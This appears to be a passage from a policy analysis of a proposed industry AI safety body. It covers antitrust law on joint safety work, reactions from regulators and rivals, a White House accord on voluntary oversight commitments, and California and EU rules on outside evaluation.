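US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The table shows roughly where joint safety work falls.

| Joint decision | Legal risk | Reason |
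|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about attacks | Low | Antitrust authorities have said that companies may share cybersecurity information |
| Writing a common safety test | Fairly low | Each company still decides what to build and when to sell it |
| Certifying auditors or refusing members | Higher | The decision could shut out a supplier or a rival |
| Delaying releases or slowing development together | Highest | Customers get less, later, as they would from a cartel |

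Standards bodies have faced legal trouble over the third kind. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable over a letter suggesting that a company's boiler device was unsafe. Volunteers on one of the society's committees, including a man who worked for a competitor, had helped produce the letter. SAFA would run a similar risk if Google's staff helped judge a start-up's model.

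A joint slowdown is harder to defend under antitrust law. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The obvious defence, that competition makes AI companies careless, is similar to one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. An association of engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court held that a group cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

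*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together could attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic had asked for official guidance on what was allowed. In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety and had been doing so for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, while Amodei also wants to limit the rate of progress and called coordination for "pacing" "legally challenging". SAFA's four reported functions need much less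 legal protection than a slowdown would. Several antitrust experts thought existing law allowed even coordination to prevent a catastrophe. They pointed to the authorities' statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which supports sharing warnings much better than it supports a pause.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, responded on 15 September, the day OpenAI confirmed its plans. Stressing that this was his personal opinion, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the established companies cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal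 regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's "narrow waiver".

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not rule out giving the companies some help. A Lawfare article proposes that the FTC and the Justice Department publish guidance confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would reassure cautious lawyers without legalising a cartel. It would not stop private lawsuits, however, and Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

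### Objections and replies

Zuckerberg's alternative makes each company answer for its own products, with the advantage that nobody can shift blame to a committee. But it does nothing about the competitive pressure to cut safety work.

Smaller competitors object to who would write the rules. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they serve.

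Hassabis's proposal would address part of this complaint by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board. Nobody has reported that SAFA would offer them seats. If SAFA leaves them out at first, they avoid the cost of compliance, but their largest competitors get to write the standards they may have to meet later. Some standards would suit closed models better. For example, a developer required to fix weaknesses after release cannot do so on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Because this is a real difference in risk, a fair standard might still be stricter for open models, but it would be more convincing if their developers had helped to write it.

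Others doubt that companies should police themselves at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf does not think that is a reason to trust him with so much power. Two days before The Information's report on SAFA, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Nick Clegg, who had welcomed Meta's entry to the FMF when he worked at Meta, also criticized self-policing that month.

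Amodei essentially replies that voluntary standards can start now and that outside evaluators would make them verifiable. The first point is strong, given how the executive order stalled. The second is weaker, because evaluators can discover that a company has broken a standard without being able to do anything about it. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary work is not enough, since in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treats these principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

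### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and so did Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four voluntary commitments. Each company should:

- monitor its models with internal controls during training and deployment;
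- have an internal team oversee those controls;
- have an outside party assess its safety practices independently;
- have an independent committee of its board receive reports from both.

The accord has no penalties. Its original text set no deadlines either, though the companies and the administration agreed on some in December. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, says that every signatory already had all four layers and that the companies had publicly asked for stricter rules than the ones they signed. It adds that if Congress later turns the accord into law, the largest companies will have written the rules and will already meet them, while smaller ones will have to build all four layers from scratch.

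The accord could help SAFA in two ways. Six companies now need an outside assessor, but the accord sets no qualifications for assessors, and SAFA's standards for auditors could fill that gap. The companies also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which the Center for AI Safety suggests could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The promise might well make the FTC less likely to sue over such meetings, but a White House document cannot by itself change antitrust law or bind private plaintiffs.

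The same sentence could also make SAFA less necessary. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed new oversight, have now agreed that their companies will take part in meetings on standards, while SAFA might start with only three companies. The accord also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Zuckerberg's view. Companies that prefer weaker standards could decline to join SAFA and cite the accord's meetings as the reason.

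### Laws on outside checks

Some governments already require parts of what SAFA would ask developers to do voluntarily. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish and to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit. The company in the invented case could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it launched its model in breach of its own framework. That sum is small for a frontier developer but larger than any penalty SAFA is known to be able to impose. Because the company writes its own framework, a shared SAFA standard could give a court a firmer basis for judging the company's conduct.

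The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers of the most powerful models to let qualified independent evaluators test them. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the AI Act behind it binds every company that sells such models in Europe. The European Commission can examine a model itself and fine the developer. If SAFA certified enough auditors, developers would find it much harder to claim that no qualified evaluator was available.
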